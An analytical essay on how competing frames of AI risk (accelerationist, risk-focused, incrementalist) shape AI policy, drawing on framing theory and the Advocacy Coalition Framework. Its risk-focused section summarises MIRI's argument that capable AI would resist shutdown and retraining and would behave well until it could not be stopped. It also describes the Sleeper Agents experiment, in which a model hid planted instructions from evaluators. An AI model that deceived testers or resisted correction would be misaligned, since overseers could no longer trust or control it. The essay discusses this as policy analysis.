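# Competing frames of AI risk and how they shape which safety policies gain traction

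## What a frame is and how researchers study frames in politics

In sociology and political science, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that covers what the problem is, what people should do about it and why they should act. Several frames compete in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Some people think the main danger is building AI too slowly. Others think advanced AI could kill everyone, and still others see AI as one more technology for courts, regulators and standards bodies to manage as harms emerge. Campaigners, companies and officials press these views on legislators, who have passed some AI bills and dropped others. It is hard to tell how much the frames influenced these outcomes, because money, party loyalty, news events and the rules of legislatures also affect which bills become law.

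### From Goffman to social movements

The sociologist Erving Goffman popularized the idea of frames in his 1974 book *Frame Analysis*. He described them as "schemata of interpretation" that let people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what goes on around them. An onlooker might see two men grappling on a pavement as fighting, rehearsing or playing, depending on the frame. Political researchers kept the word but changed much of the concept. *Debates in Frame Analysis*, an online guide to the method, suggests that scholars now cite Goffman mainly for symbolic reasons. In 1975, the sociologist William Gamson had already complained that the approach was too loosely defined to teach to graduate students.

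The version of the concept in use today comes largely from two American sociologists of social movements, David Snow and Robert Benford. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) extended Goffman's idea to how people come to take part in movements. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed the field, which had grown from one reference in the index *Sociological Abstracts* in 1986 to 43 in 1998. Benford and Snow criticized older scholarship for taking a movement's ideas as given, as if grievances turned into demands by themselves. Activists have to work out together what is wrong, whom to blame and what to ask for, while opponents offer other accounts. Benford and Snow call this work framing, and its product a collective action frame.

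A frame is smaller and more purposeful than an ideology. In *Clarifying the Relationship between Framing and Ideology* (2000), a reply to critics, Snow and Benford describe ideology as a stock of values and beliefs from which activists take what they need, so movements on opposite sides of politics can draw on the same ideology. They add that framing is easier to study, because a researcher can watch people frame an issue in a meeting but cannot watch an ideology.

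### Diagnosis, remedy and the call to act

Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. The first, diagnostic framing, identifies a problem and who or what causes it. People who agree on the problem often disagree about the cause. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, which Benford studied, peace groups feared the same weapons but quarrelled bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. People can also blame one party and direct their anger at another. Dutch farmers in one survey held the European Union responsible for their troubles but were angry at the Dutch government.

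Prognostic framing proposes a remedy. Some research finds that the diagnosis limits which remedies look reasonable. For example, a group that blames the defence industry for the arms race is unlikely to support a campaign of moral renewal. But people who share a diagnosis can still disagree about the remedy. The American movement against the death penalty split between those who wanted abolition and litigators who concentrated on saving individual clients.

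Motivational framing gives people a reason to act now, moving them "from the balcony to the barricades", as Benford and Snow put it. Disarmament activists gave four kinds of reason: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could succeed, and decent people had a duty to try. These reasons conflicted, because the more activists stressed the severity and urgency of the nuclear threat, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They compensated by talking about duty. Campaigners who warn that AI could end humanity face a similar difficulty.

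### Why some frames catch on

Resonance is how well a frame fits what an audience already believes and has experienced. Benford and Snow argue that it depends partly on credibility. A frame is more credible when the activists' claims are consistent with one another and with their conduct, when something in the world looks like evidence for those claims, and when the audience trusts the speaker. Disarmament groups had former members of the defence establishment speak at their events to gain that trust. The evidence can be weak as long as it persuades some particular group. Benford and Snow give the example of the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves believing that a spacecraft was following a comet.

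Resonance also depends on how close a frame is to people's values, their daily lives and their culture's stories. Feminist appeals did badly in the Czech Republic in the 1990s in part because many women associated equality at work with exhausting jobs that an unpopular communist state had imposed on them. Benford and Snow call this closeness "salience". In the chapters that follow, the word has the meaning pollsters give it, which is how important the public considers an issue compared with other issues.

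Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord*, tested part of this theory on people at protests. Frames resonated more with them when they touched everyday life than when they were abstract, technical or distant, and when they blamed a specific person or organisation rather than a general actor or an intangible cause. This suggests that an AI campaign that names a company and a lost job would start with an advantage over one about a system that does not exist yet. But these people had already chosen to protest, and the same frames may not resonate with voters or committee chairs.

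Counterframing is the attempt to rebut or neutralise another group's account of an issue, and a movement that expects it may change its own demands in advance. Chinese students in 1989 expected the state to call them counterrevolutionaries, so they presented their aims as reform and stressed devotion to the community. Allies also disagree about framing. Benford found activists in Austin, Texas, arguing over how to present the nuclear threat to mobilise the most people, a separate question from whether the threat was real.

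Movements also adjust their frames to reach people who do not yet share them. Snow and his colleagues distinguished four ways of doing so:

- Frame bridging joins two separate frames so that their supporters can back the same demand. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund tied their case to those of peace, ecology, women's and labour groups.
- Frame amplification takes a belief or value that the audience already holds and sharpens it, as in the slogan "Homeless, Not Helpless".
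- Frame extension widens a movement's frame to take in concerns that matter to possible recruits. The American Federation of Labor did this under pressure from the market and from politics.
- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. A Black feminist collective used FBI statistics and social science to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape.

Two of the studies that Benford and Snow review found that widening a frame set off disputes within movements about purity and turf. The sociologists Gerhards and Rucht, who studied the West German campaigns, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, but only if people can plausibly connect the problems.

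### Three frames in the AI debate

In outline, the three frames that analysts most need for AI policy look like this.

| Frame | Problem | Remedy | Call to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Slow development and premature rules | Build faster and hold off new restrictions | Each delay costs lives, growth and the lead over rivals |
| Risk-focused | Advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction | Constrain the most capable systems before anyone builds or releases them | Some mistakes leave no second chance |
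| Incrementalist | Particular uses of AI cause harms that evidence brings to light over time | Govern step by step through existing institutions | Agencies and courts can start today and correct course later |

Analysts chose these labels, and the people they describe often reject them. Someone in the third row may say that they have no frame and just follow the evidence. Other researchers divide the frames differently. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) treats scholars critical of AI as a separate group, alongside accelerationists and people worried about extinction, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study of news coverage with four narratives. Benford and Snow themselves thought that naming ever more types of frame had brought diminishing returns.

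People with different frames of AI risk can disagree about substance as well as presentation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments of a sceptic and a believer about extinction from AI and traced their dispute to two questions that better wording would not settle: whether the argument for extinction contains anything testable, and whether its causal story is coherent.

One case shows all three. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's ability to hack. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.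 In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

An accelerationist would begin with the defenders who were not on Anthropic's list. If the model was only seven months ahead of trend, other developers would soon match it, and until then hospitals and small firms had to do without a tool that large organisations already had. They would argue for wider access sooner, and that the June launch suggests April's caution was excessive. An accelerationist could also cite Epoch AI's doubts and call the alarm hype, though that is hard to reconcile with the claim that defenders urgently needed the model.

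In the risk-focused frame, the striking fact is that one company made the decision alone, about a model it had already trained, and a competitor could have chosen otherwise. The remedy is a binding test or limit that applies before training or release. It is urgent because the next jump might be larger and might involve something worse than hacking. On this reading, the June launch shows how briefly a voluntary restriction can last.

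An incrementalist would see a familiar problem in computer security, where people who discover a flaw commonly give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. On this view, Anthropic's staged release extends that practice to a new kind of product. An incrementalist would also see the June safeguards as an ordinary correction. The sensible next steps would be to have a public body routinely carry out reviews like Epoch AI's, and to write down who gets early access and on what terms.

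All three could agree on the facts but would disagree about which fact should come first, and the law each would write follows fairly directly from that choice.

### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

Frame analysis deals with how people present an issue. The Advocacy Coalition Framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s, starts from what people believe and whom they work with. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain how it works in *The advocacy coalition framework*. The framework's unit of study is a policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory and everyone who tries to influence policy there, including officials, companies, scientists and journalists.

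Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith sort beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how far the state should interfere in markets. Policy core beliefs apply those values to the subsystem, for example that governments should license advanced AI. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how large a model must be before it needs a licence. An advocacy coalition is a group of actors who share policy core beliefs and coordinate over years, and studies usually find between one and five in a subsystem. The framework predicts that allies and opponents on a major controversy will stay the same for a decade or so, and that members will give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in their policy core beliefs. Researchers have found both stable coalitions and a good deal of defection. Weible and Nohrstedt also describe a "devil shift", the tendency of people in a policy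 fight to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are.

In the Advocacy Coalition Framework, policy can change along four paths: an event outside the subsystem, an event inside it, learning that alters what coalition members believe, or a negotiated agreement. Negotiation is most likely when both sides find the status quo unacceptable and have nowhere else to take their case. No path is enough by itself, because a coalition still has to exploit the opening. The case studies in Jenkins-Smith and Weible's *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2025) show that scholars are still revising the framework. The symposium *Global Governance of Emerging Technologies and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* applies it to military AI and other technologies.

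*The Dynamics of AI Policymaking in the US*, co-written by Maya Müller-Perron, finds two competing coalitions in American AI policy under President Biden. The researchers call those who want minimal regulation "innovation regulationists" and those who want stricter controls "ethical regulationists".

Frame analysis and the advocacy coalition framework can lead to different conclusions about the same people. If a lobbyist talks about jobs at one meeting and national security at the next, a frame analyst will record two frames where Sabatier would record one unchanged belief. Two groups with opposed beliefs can also vote together once, for separate reasons, without forming an advocacy coalition. The coalition framework is hard to apply to AI policy so far because Weible and Nohrstedt recommend studying a subsystem over ten years or more, and most of the legislative fights over the most capable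 AI models are much younger than that. The framework also assumes that policies put the winning coalition's beliefs into practice, which a sceptic about the power of ideas would want proved.

### Did the frame do the work?

*How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues that beliefs influence AI policy especially strongly because the technology is new, fast-moving and poorly understood even by experts, so policymakers rely on stories they already know. This is a plausible reason to take frames seriously, but a frame may accompany a policy without causing it, and framing researchers have often been careless about the difference. Benford and Snow concede that studies of framing contests explain little about why one side wins, beyond the circular statement that the winners had the more resonant frame. Benford (1997), in a critique of the field he helped to found, had already called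 for systematic empirical studies.

Suppose a legislature required outside security tests for powerful AI models in the summer of 2026, after months of speeches about catastrophe. At least four explanations would fit these facts besides the apparent one, that the risk-focused frame led to the requirement.

Material interests are the first thing to check before crediting the frame. Firms that sell testing might have lobbied for the law, and large developers might have welcomed a cost that smaller rivals could not bear. The sociologist Steve Valocchi found that the American civil rights movement's "rights frame" won out over alternatives because of who controlled funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed, not because of cultural resonance. Interests can also change what resonates, as when some long-standing frames lost their appeal to American farmers as the farm economy changed.

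Party is another possible explanation. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. *How New Issues Become Polarized* examines how partisanship develops, using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states and debates over enacted laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. When votes follow party lines, each party may be using a frame only to explain a position it would have taken anyway.

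Events could also have had this effect. The capability jump in Mythos Preview, for example, might have alarmed legislators who had never listened to a speech about extinction. The effects of events and frames are hard to separate because somebody has to interpret an event before it can move anyone, and the event then changes which interpretations people will accept. Stephen Ellingson's study of Cincinnati before the Civil War found that arguments about abolishing slavery helped make riots possible, and that the riots then changed the debate.

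Institutions alone may explain why a policy succeeds or fails. A bill can pass because a friendly committee had jurisdiction, or fail because the session ended. Weible and Nohrstedt predict that the core of a policy will last as long as the coalition that made it holds power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher level of government imposes a change. A federal override could therefore end a state AI law even if the arguments for the law remained as persuasive as before.

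A study by Daniel Cress and Snow, summarised by Benford and Snow, comes nearest to comparing framing with other explanations for success. It covered 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and examined which combinations of organisation, tactics, political conditions and framing went with success. Six combinations led to results, and a clear diagnosis or remedy appeared most consistently across them. No other condition appeared in more than three. Benford and Snow say that one such study is far from conclusive. Clear framing also may not have caused the success, since being well run may help a group both argue clearly and win.

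Better evidence that a frame influenced policy would come from cases where the argument changed but other possible causes stayed the same. Researchers can create such cases in experiments by showing similar people different wordings and comparing their answers, although survey opinions are weak evidence of how legislators will vote. Outside experiments, one useful sign is a legislator who breaks with party and donors and gives the frame as the reason, preferably before the vote. Another is a pair of states with similar politics that respond differently to the same event after different arguments had taken hold in each.

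The text of a bill may be the best available record of whether a frame affected policy. If sponsors stop talking about catastrophe and start talking about transparency, and the next draft drops liability for disasters and adds a duty to publish safety plans, that is evidence that the new argument affected the bill's substance. If only the title and the press release change, the new frame affected only how the bill was presented. Even when a clause is rewritten, researchers need to know which change came first, because a company's lawyers may have proposed the amendment and the sponsor may have found the new argument afterwards to explain it.

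## The accelerationist frame: delay is the main danger

Accelerationists include technology investors, an online movement called effective accelerationism, and much of the second Trump administration. They give three reasons for speed: slow development means less growth and more deaths, regulation protects the largest companies, and hesitation would let China win the AI race. Each reason leads to different policies, some of which conflict.

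### Effective accelerationism

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account, traces effective accelerationism (e/acc) to a May 2022 Twitter post by a pseudonymous user, Beff Jezos. Two months later, Jezos and another pseudonymous writer, bayeslord, set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from a physics theory that matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more energy from their surroundings and dissipate it. They treat life, intelligence and companies as successive examples of this tendency. In their view, capitalism is itself a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. They advise speeding the process up and not steering it from above.

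The case against steering does not depend on the physics. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators use simple models of a chaotic system, that information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top damages everything below. They also argue that regulators tend to suppress variety because a uniform society is easier to control. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness, and infer that a society that allows many experiments will eventually overtake one that allows few.

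A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc* objects that a tendency of the universe is not good merely because it exists. The commenter says supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless. But there would be little reason to campaign for an outcome that was certain. Fisher's theorem does not show that the tendency is good either, because populations adapt to whatever their environment rewards, which may not be what their members want.

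Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect intelligence to move into machines to spread beyond the solar system. Many people who use the label seem to have more ordinary aims. *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the view that most of them are apolitical, like new technology, and see a ban on AI much as they would see a ban on penicillin.

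### Growth and cures forgone

The best-known statement of the frame is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. The manifesto argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. In his view, rich societies are losing population and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology. Andreessen considers AI more important than other inventions because people can apply it to almost any problem, including many common causes of death. He concludes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

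He names Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints". He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He blames that principle for holding back civilian nuclear power. The example suits the argument well because nobody can identify the people who died for lack of a nuclear power station.

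*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held up most other technologies too. Another essay there, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that extinction would destroy so many future lives that even a small cut in the risk justifies a long delay. It replies that AI threatens the eight billion people alive now, not the whole future, so the threat to them should be weighed against the benefits to the billions whom AI could save or help. This assumes that some worthwhile civilisation, presumably one of machines, would continue after humans died out.

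Even on those terms, whether delay is justified depends heavily on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that could have been prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Accelerationists therefore have to believe either that the risk is tiny or that delay would do almost nothing to reduce it.

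Andreessen thinks the risk of extinction from AI is tiny. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), published four months before the manifesto, calls the fear of it a "category error". He argues that AI is code that people own and control, and that it has no more wish to kill than a toaster has. He also asks what would falsify the fear, one of the questions that divided the sceptic and the believer in *Why They Disagree*. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay, points out that Andreessen elsewhere credits the same code with infinite patience and compassion. Jezos and bayeslord would not accept the toaster comparison either, since they look forward to machine minds that succeed ours.

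If delay is the main danger, the remedy is to pass no new rules for AI and remove old ones. Andreessen argues that hacking, fraud and bioterrorism are already crimes, that governments can ban new harmful uses as they appear, and that defenders should use AI too. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, proposes to ask businesses which federal regulations hold AI back and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past cases against companies. It also recommends that agencies limit a state's AI funding if its rules would hinder the funding's purpose.

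But the White House also says in the plan that the bottleneck is often slow adoption, especially in health care, rather than a shortage of capable models. Andreessen made a similar point in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, an interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, where he worried that doctors' licensing and teachers' unions would in effect outlaw AI medicine and teaching. If he is right, the lives at stake in the near term depend more on hospital and licensing rules than on how fast companies train the next model. A government could then loosen those rules and restrict the pace of training, with much less loss of life than the word "murder" suggests.

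### Regulation that protects large firms

For his second diagnosis, Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely wanted to ban alcohol for the good of society, and "bootleggers" supported the ban because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he argues, the Baptists are people who really believe the technology could cause catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if licences and safety rules kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, an outcome economists call regulatory capture.

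He wants governments to let both large companies and start-ups build freely, without protecting either, and to put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI. The White House shares some of these aims. Its plan quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". The plan also supports open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and proposes improving the market in computing power so that start-ups do not have to sign the long contracts that large cloud companies demand.

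The mechanism is plausible, because a rule that requires lawyers, auditors and a safety team takes a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. Three weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI models, which is what the theory predicts.

Andreessen's main historical example is weaker. He says that large banks co-opted the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, and that the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now much larger. But several of them had grown by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before Congress passed the law, so we cannot infer from their size today how large they would be without it.

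AI companies' behaviour since then only partly fits the theory. If regulation mainly helped large firms, they should welcome it, but in August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs) that spends on elections and opposes strict AI rules. Fortune (2025) quoted its launch statement, which promised to fight policies that stifle innovation, help China gain AI superiority or keep AI's benefits from reaching the world, a list that did not include regulatory capture. Large businesses also praised the Action Plan's deregulation. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the chip designer Arm and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large American companies, although the White House chose friendly voices.

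Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, an Associated Press report (Superville and Tang, 2026). The bootlegger theory predicts that leading companies would favour a slowdown that froze their lead, but it less easily explains why OpenAI's president was paying for the opposite policy.

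It seems to me that whether a rule favours incumbents depends mostly on whom it covers.

Some state bills on advanced AI impose duties only on developers with the most computing power or revenue, so the burden falls on incumbents. Requiring every developer to hold a licence, including volunteers working on an open model, would come much closer to creating the cartel Andreessen describes. Jacobs adds that Andreessen's suspicion of people with paid positions should extend to investors like Andreessen, who grows richer as AI succeeds.

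### The race with China

In the same essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance in AI the technology's greatest single risk. He argues that the Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad. He proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose."

The administration has made this its main argument. The Action Plan's introduction describes a race for global dominance in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Leading the Future uses the same argument. When the network launched, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz called AI "a race with China", according to CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that its leaders still described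 light regulation as crucial to that race in April 2026. When reporters asked President Trump about Amodei's proposal in September, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang report that he accepted a need for some regulation, gave no specifics, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Later that month he signed an order, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which people worried about extinction use for the systems they fear most.

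Accelerationists also argue that the race with China calls for faster construction. The White House says in its plan that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. It proposes to exempt more data centres from environmental review, open federal land to them, keep existing power plants running and connect new ones sooner. In July 2026, Trump said again that rapid energy construction was essential to keeping the US lead in AI, and that consumers should not bear the cost, according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026). That promise responds to a political problem, since Americans in both parties have complained about electricity bills, water and lost farmland near data centres.

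The other remedy is preemption, in which a single federal law overrides the different rules in each state. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls for a national framework to protect "interstate algorithmic commerce". The 2025 plan itself was milder and said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Leading the Future's Republican affiliate now pushes for federal rules that would override stronger state protections, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending.

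### How common the race story was

The race story was familiar well before Trump's second term. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and the study used keywords to look for four frames in them. For example, it counted the Competition frame when a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" appeared within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

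| Frame | AI as | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | A replacement for human labour | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | A source of enormous wealth | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | Weapons beyond human control | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but the search found only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, that used any of them. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 of the remaining articles by hand and found six that the search should have caught. At that rate, it missed about 2,900. Even counting those, around 95 percent of articles mentioning AI used none of the frames. Many were financial reports, advertisements or stories that mentioned AI in passing.

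These figures are weak evidence that the public was worried about China. The Competition frame included business rivalry, and Google was the organisation mentioned most often in those articles. More than a fifth of the frame's uses came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. As a share of AI coverage, the frame peaked in 2015 and later levelled off, so much of the rise in raw numbers came from the growth of AI coverage. In 2015 the Killer Robots frame, whose search terms included "existential risk", was almost as common. The study also ends two years before ChatGPT's release. Still, it shows that politicians who talk about a race are using a story that journalists and companies had already made familiar. Imbrie and colleagues warned that if general news outlets settled on the Competition frame, countries might find it harder to cooperate on safety testing and standards.

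### Does the China argument hold up?

China regulates AI too, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content and training data. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content as well. Chinese developers have stayed close enough behind American ones that in September 2026 the *AI and Emerging Technology* page of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, called for policies to preserve the US lead.

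So the claim that any rule before release hands victory to a rival looks wrong. The narrower claim that a limit on training would do so holds up better, because China's rules are little evidence against it. They mainly govern what public services may produce and do not cap how capable a model can be. Accelerationists could also say the rules are one reason China is behind, though its limited access to advanced chips is an obvious alternative explanation.

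The danger of delay also depends on what the winner would gain. If the winner gains market share and influence over standards, as the Action Plan suggests, a delay of a few months for safety tests would probably do little harm. If whoever first builds a very powerful system gains a decisive military advantage, a few months could matter a great deal, but whether the winner can control the system would matter just as much. Amodei's proposal would use some of the American lead for safety, while Trump argues that winning will itself help to deal with the risks.

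The China argument can support restrictions as easily as freedom. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the policy database AGORA's copy of the White House plan, proposes stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips and new controls on components for chip-making machines. Yet Trump reversed a ban on chip sales to China that same month, according to *White House Resets U.S. AI Policy*. Defenders of such sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. Critics in Trump's camp think the sales help China catch up.

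Open models raise a similar conflict, because a Chinese company can download them as easily as an American start-up can. The White House responds that American open models could become the global standard. That may be true, but someone who mainly fears Chinese military power still has good reason to keep the most capable models closed, even though releasing them could help prevent a cartel.

### Acceleration with rules or without

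Andreessen would allow bans on particular bad uses but distrusts any broader system of restrictions. He argues from his experience of social media that once a framework for restricting harmful content exists, agencies and activists will keep widening it. On this view, even a modest AI law is dangerous because later officials will add to it.

In *Failing the Future*, Anton Leicht (2026), a policy writer who wants the pro-technology camp to survive, thinks this approach will backfire. He grants that by the spring of 2026 stalling had "worked" in the sense that Congress had passed neither a moratorium on state AI laws nor substantial regulation. But he expects comprehensive rules eventually, and people who deny the need for rules cannot help write them. In the meantime, he expects careless companies to cause harms that voters can see, while AI's benefits are harder to notice and credit to AI.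 He estimates that capabilities become widely available about nine months after the most advanced models first have them, so serious misuse could arrive before the 2028 presidential election. Moderate politicians would then have no record on AI risk to defend when they face populist rivals in their primaries.

Leicht wants accelerationists to work out now what a moderate should say when an opponent calls for a pause, and then to help pass a law that backs up that answer. He expects the law to include at least help for workers and some outside oversight of AI companies. He also wants accelerationists to spend money supporting moderates instead of attacking them. He sees a hint of this approach in an OpenAI policy blueprint that proposed light guardrails and stronger social protection, though he suspects the blueprint may be mainly public relations.

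Part of Leicht's argument is a forecast about elections, which an accelerationist could reasonably doubt. Conceding the danger in one law might also increase demand for stricter ones, as Andreessen fears. Still, parts of the pro-technology camp already sound closer to Leicht than to Andreessen's manifesto, which lists "risk management" among the ideas to defeat. In its Action Plan, the White House admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It calls for research on controlling AI and for government tests of whether the most advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. It also wants enforceable screening rules to replace voluntary promises for federally funded laboratories that order synthetic DNA.

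Politicians and campaigners have also shifted their public positions. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said AI needs regulation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a July speech, Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, described AI's promise and called its risks "equally profound" (Senator McCormick's office, 2026). He said the people he grew up with feared AI because they remembered globalisation, when the mills in his home town cut jobs and storefronts emptied. He added that politicians could not dismiss parents' worries about chatbots. Neither case proves a change of belief, since a PAC can endorse likely winners and a senator has voters to reassure. But both suggest that by summer 2026 some allies of the industry no longer thought they could win by talking about speed alone.

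## The risk-focused frame: losing control of AI is the main danger

People who hold the risk-focused frame agree with accelerationists that AI could soon become extremely powerful. But they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control and that this could end in human extinction, so they want constraints in place before anyone builds the most capable models. They include leaders of AI companies as well as leaders of nonprofits that want AI development to stop.

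### The argument for loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has warned about this danger for more than 20 years. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) sets out the full argument, starting with the claim that AI will not stop at human ability. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and took three days to become better than any person. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can often get ten times the computing power for an AI by connecting ten times as many chips. If AI also took over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. MIRI expects this to lead quickly from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks.

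MIRI then argues that any system able to finish long, difficult projects will behave as though it has goals, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, but it keeps playing to win. A system that could run an engineering project for months would need the same persistence. People can be obstacles too, because shutting the system down or retraining it for another purpose makes the original goal harder to reach. A capable enough system would therefore tend to prevent both.

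MIRI thinks this is dangerous because developers cannot choose a model's goals. They train it by rewarding outputs they like, which adjusts the model's internal numbers in ways that nobody fully understands. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste once led people to good nutrition, but now it leads them to junk food. Similarly, training might produce goals that match the developers' intentions only while the system is weak.

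Testing may not reveal the mismatch, because a system with other goals would do best to behave well until no one could stop it. MIRI cites Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiment, in which a model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and reasoned, rather poorly, about when to lie. Because the researchers had planted those instructions, the experiment is stronger evidence that a model can hide a goal from its testers than that models acquire such goals by themselves.

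The last part of the argument explains why a mistake might be permanent. More energy, material and control would help a superintelligence with almost any goal, and people need the same resources to live. Some economists' reasoning suggests that it would still gain by trading with humans, as a skilled worker gains by trading with a less skilled one. MIRI replies that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. It also expects humans to lose any conflict. It imagines a superintelligence as, at minimum, a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, or about two centuries of thought each week. It concedes that their experiments would not speed up as much.

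MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If we treat their argument as four claims, each conditional on the ones before, the claims must be about 97 percent likely on average for their combined probability to pass 90 percent. Someone who gave each claim a 50 percent chance would get a combined probability of about 6 percent.

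Many people who hold this frame are much less certain than MIRI, which quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. On another occasion he put the risk above 50 percent. The case for precautions holds even at the lower estimates. By the calculation in the previous chapter, a year's delay would be worth the lives lost to it if it cut the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, and even a 6 percent risk is many times larger than that. Whether a delay would cut the risk that much depends on what researchers did with the time.

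### Why its holders will not wait for proof

Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, the way crash investigations make planes safer. MIRI argues that this method fails for superintelligence because developers would have to solve many problems on the first critical try. Earlier, weaker systems would give only partial practice, since a system with no chance of taking over is in a different situation from one that has the chance. Waiting also makes AI development harder to stop, because businesses and infrastructure come to depend on AI.

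A milder version of the argument depends only on timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If legislators take years to agree on a rule and models change every few months, a government that waits for clear harm will be regulating models that have already been replaced.

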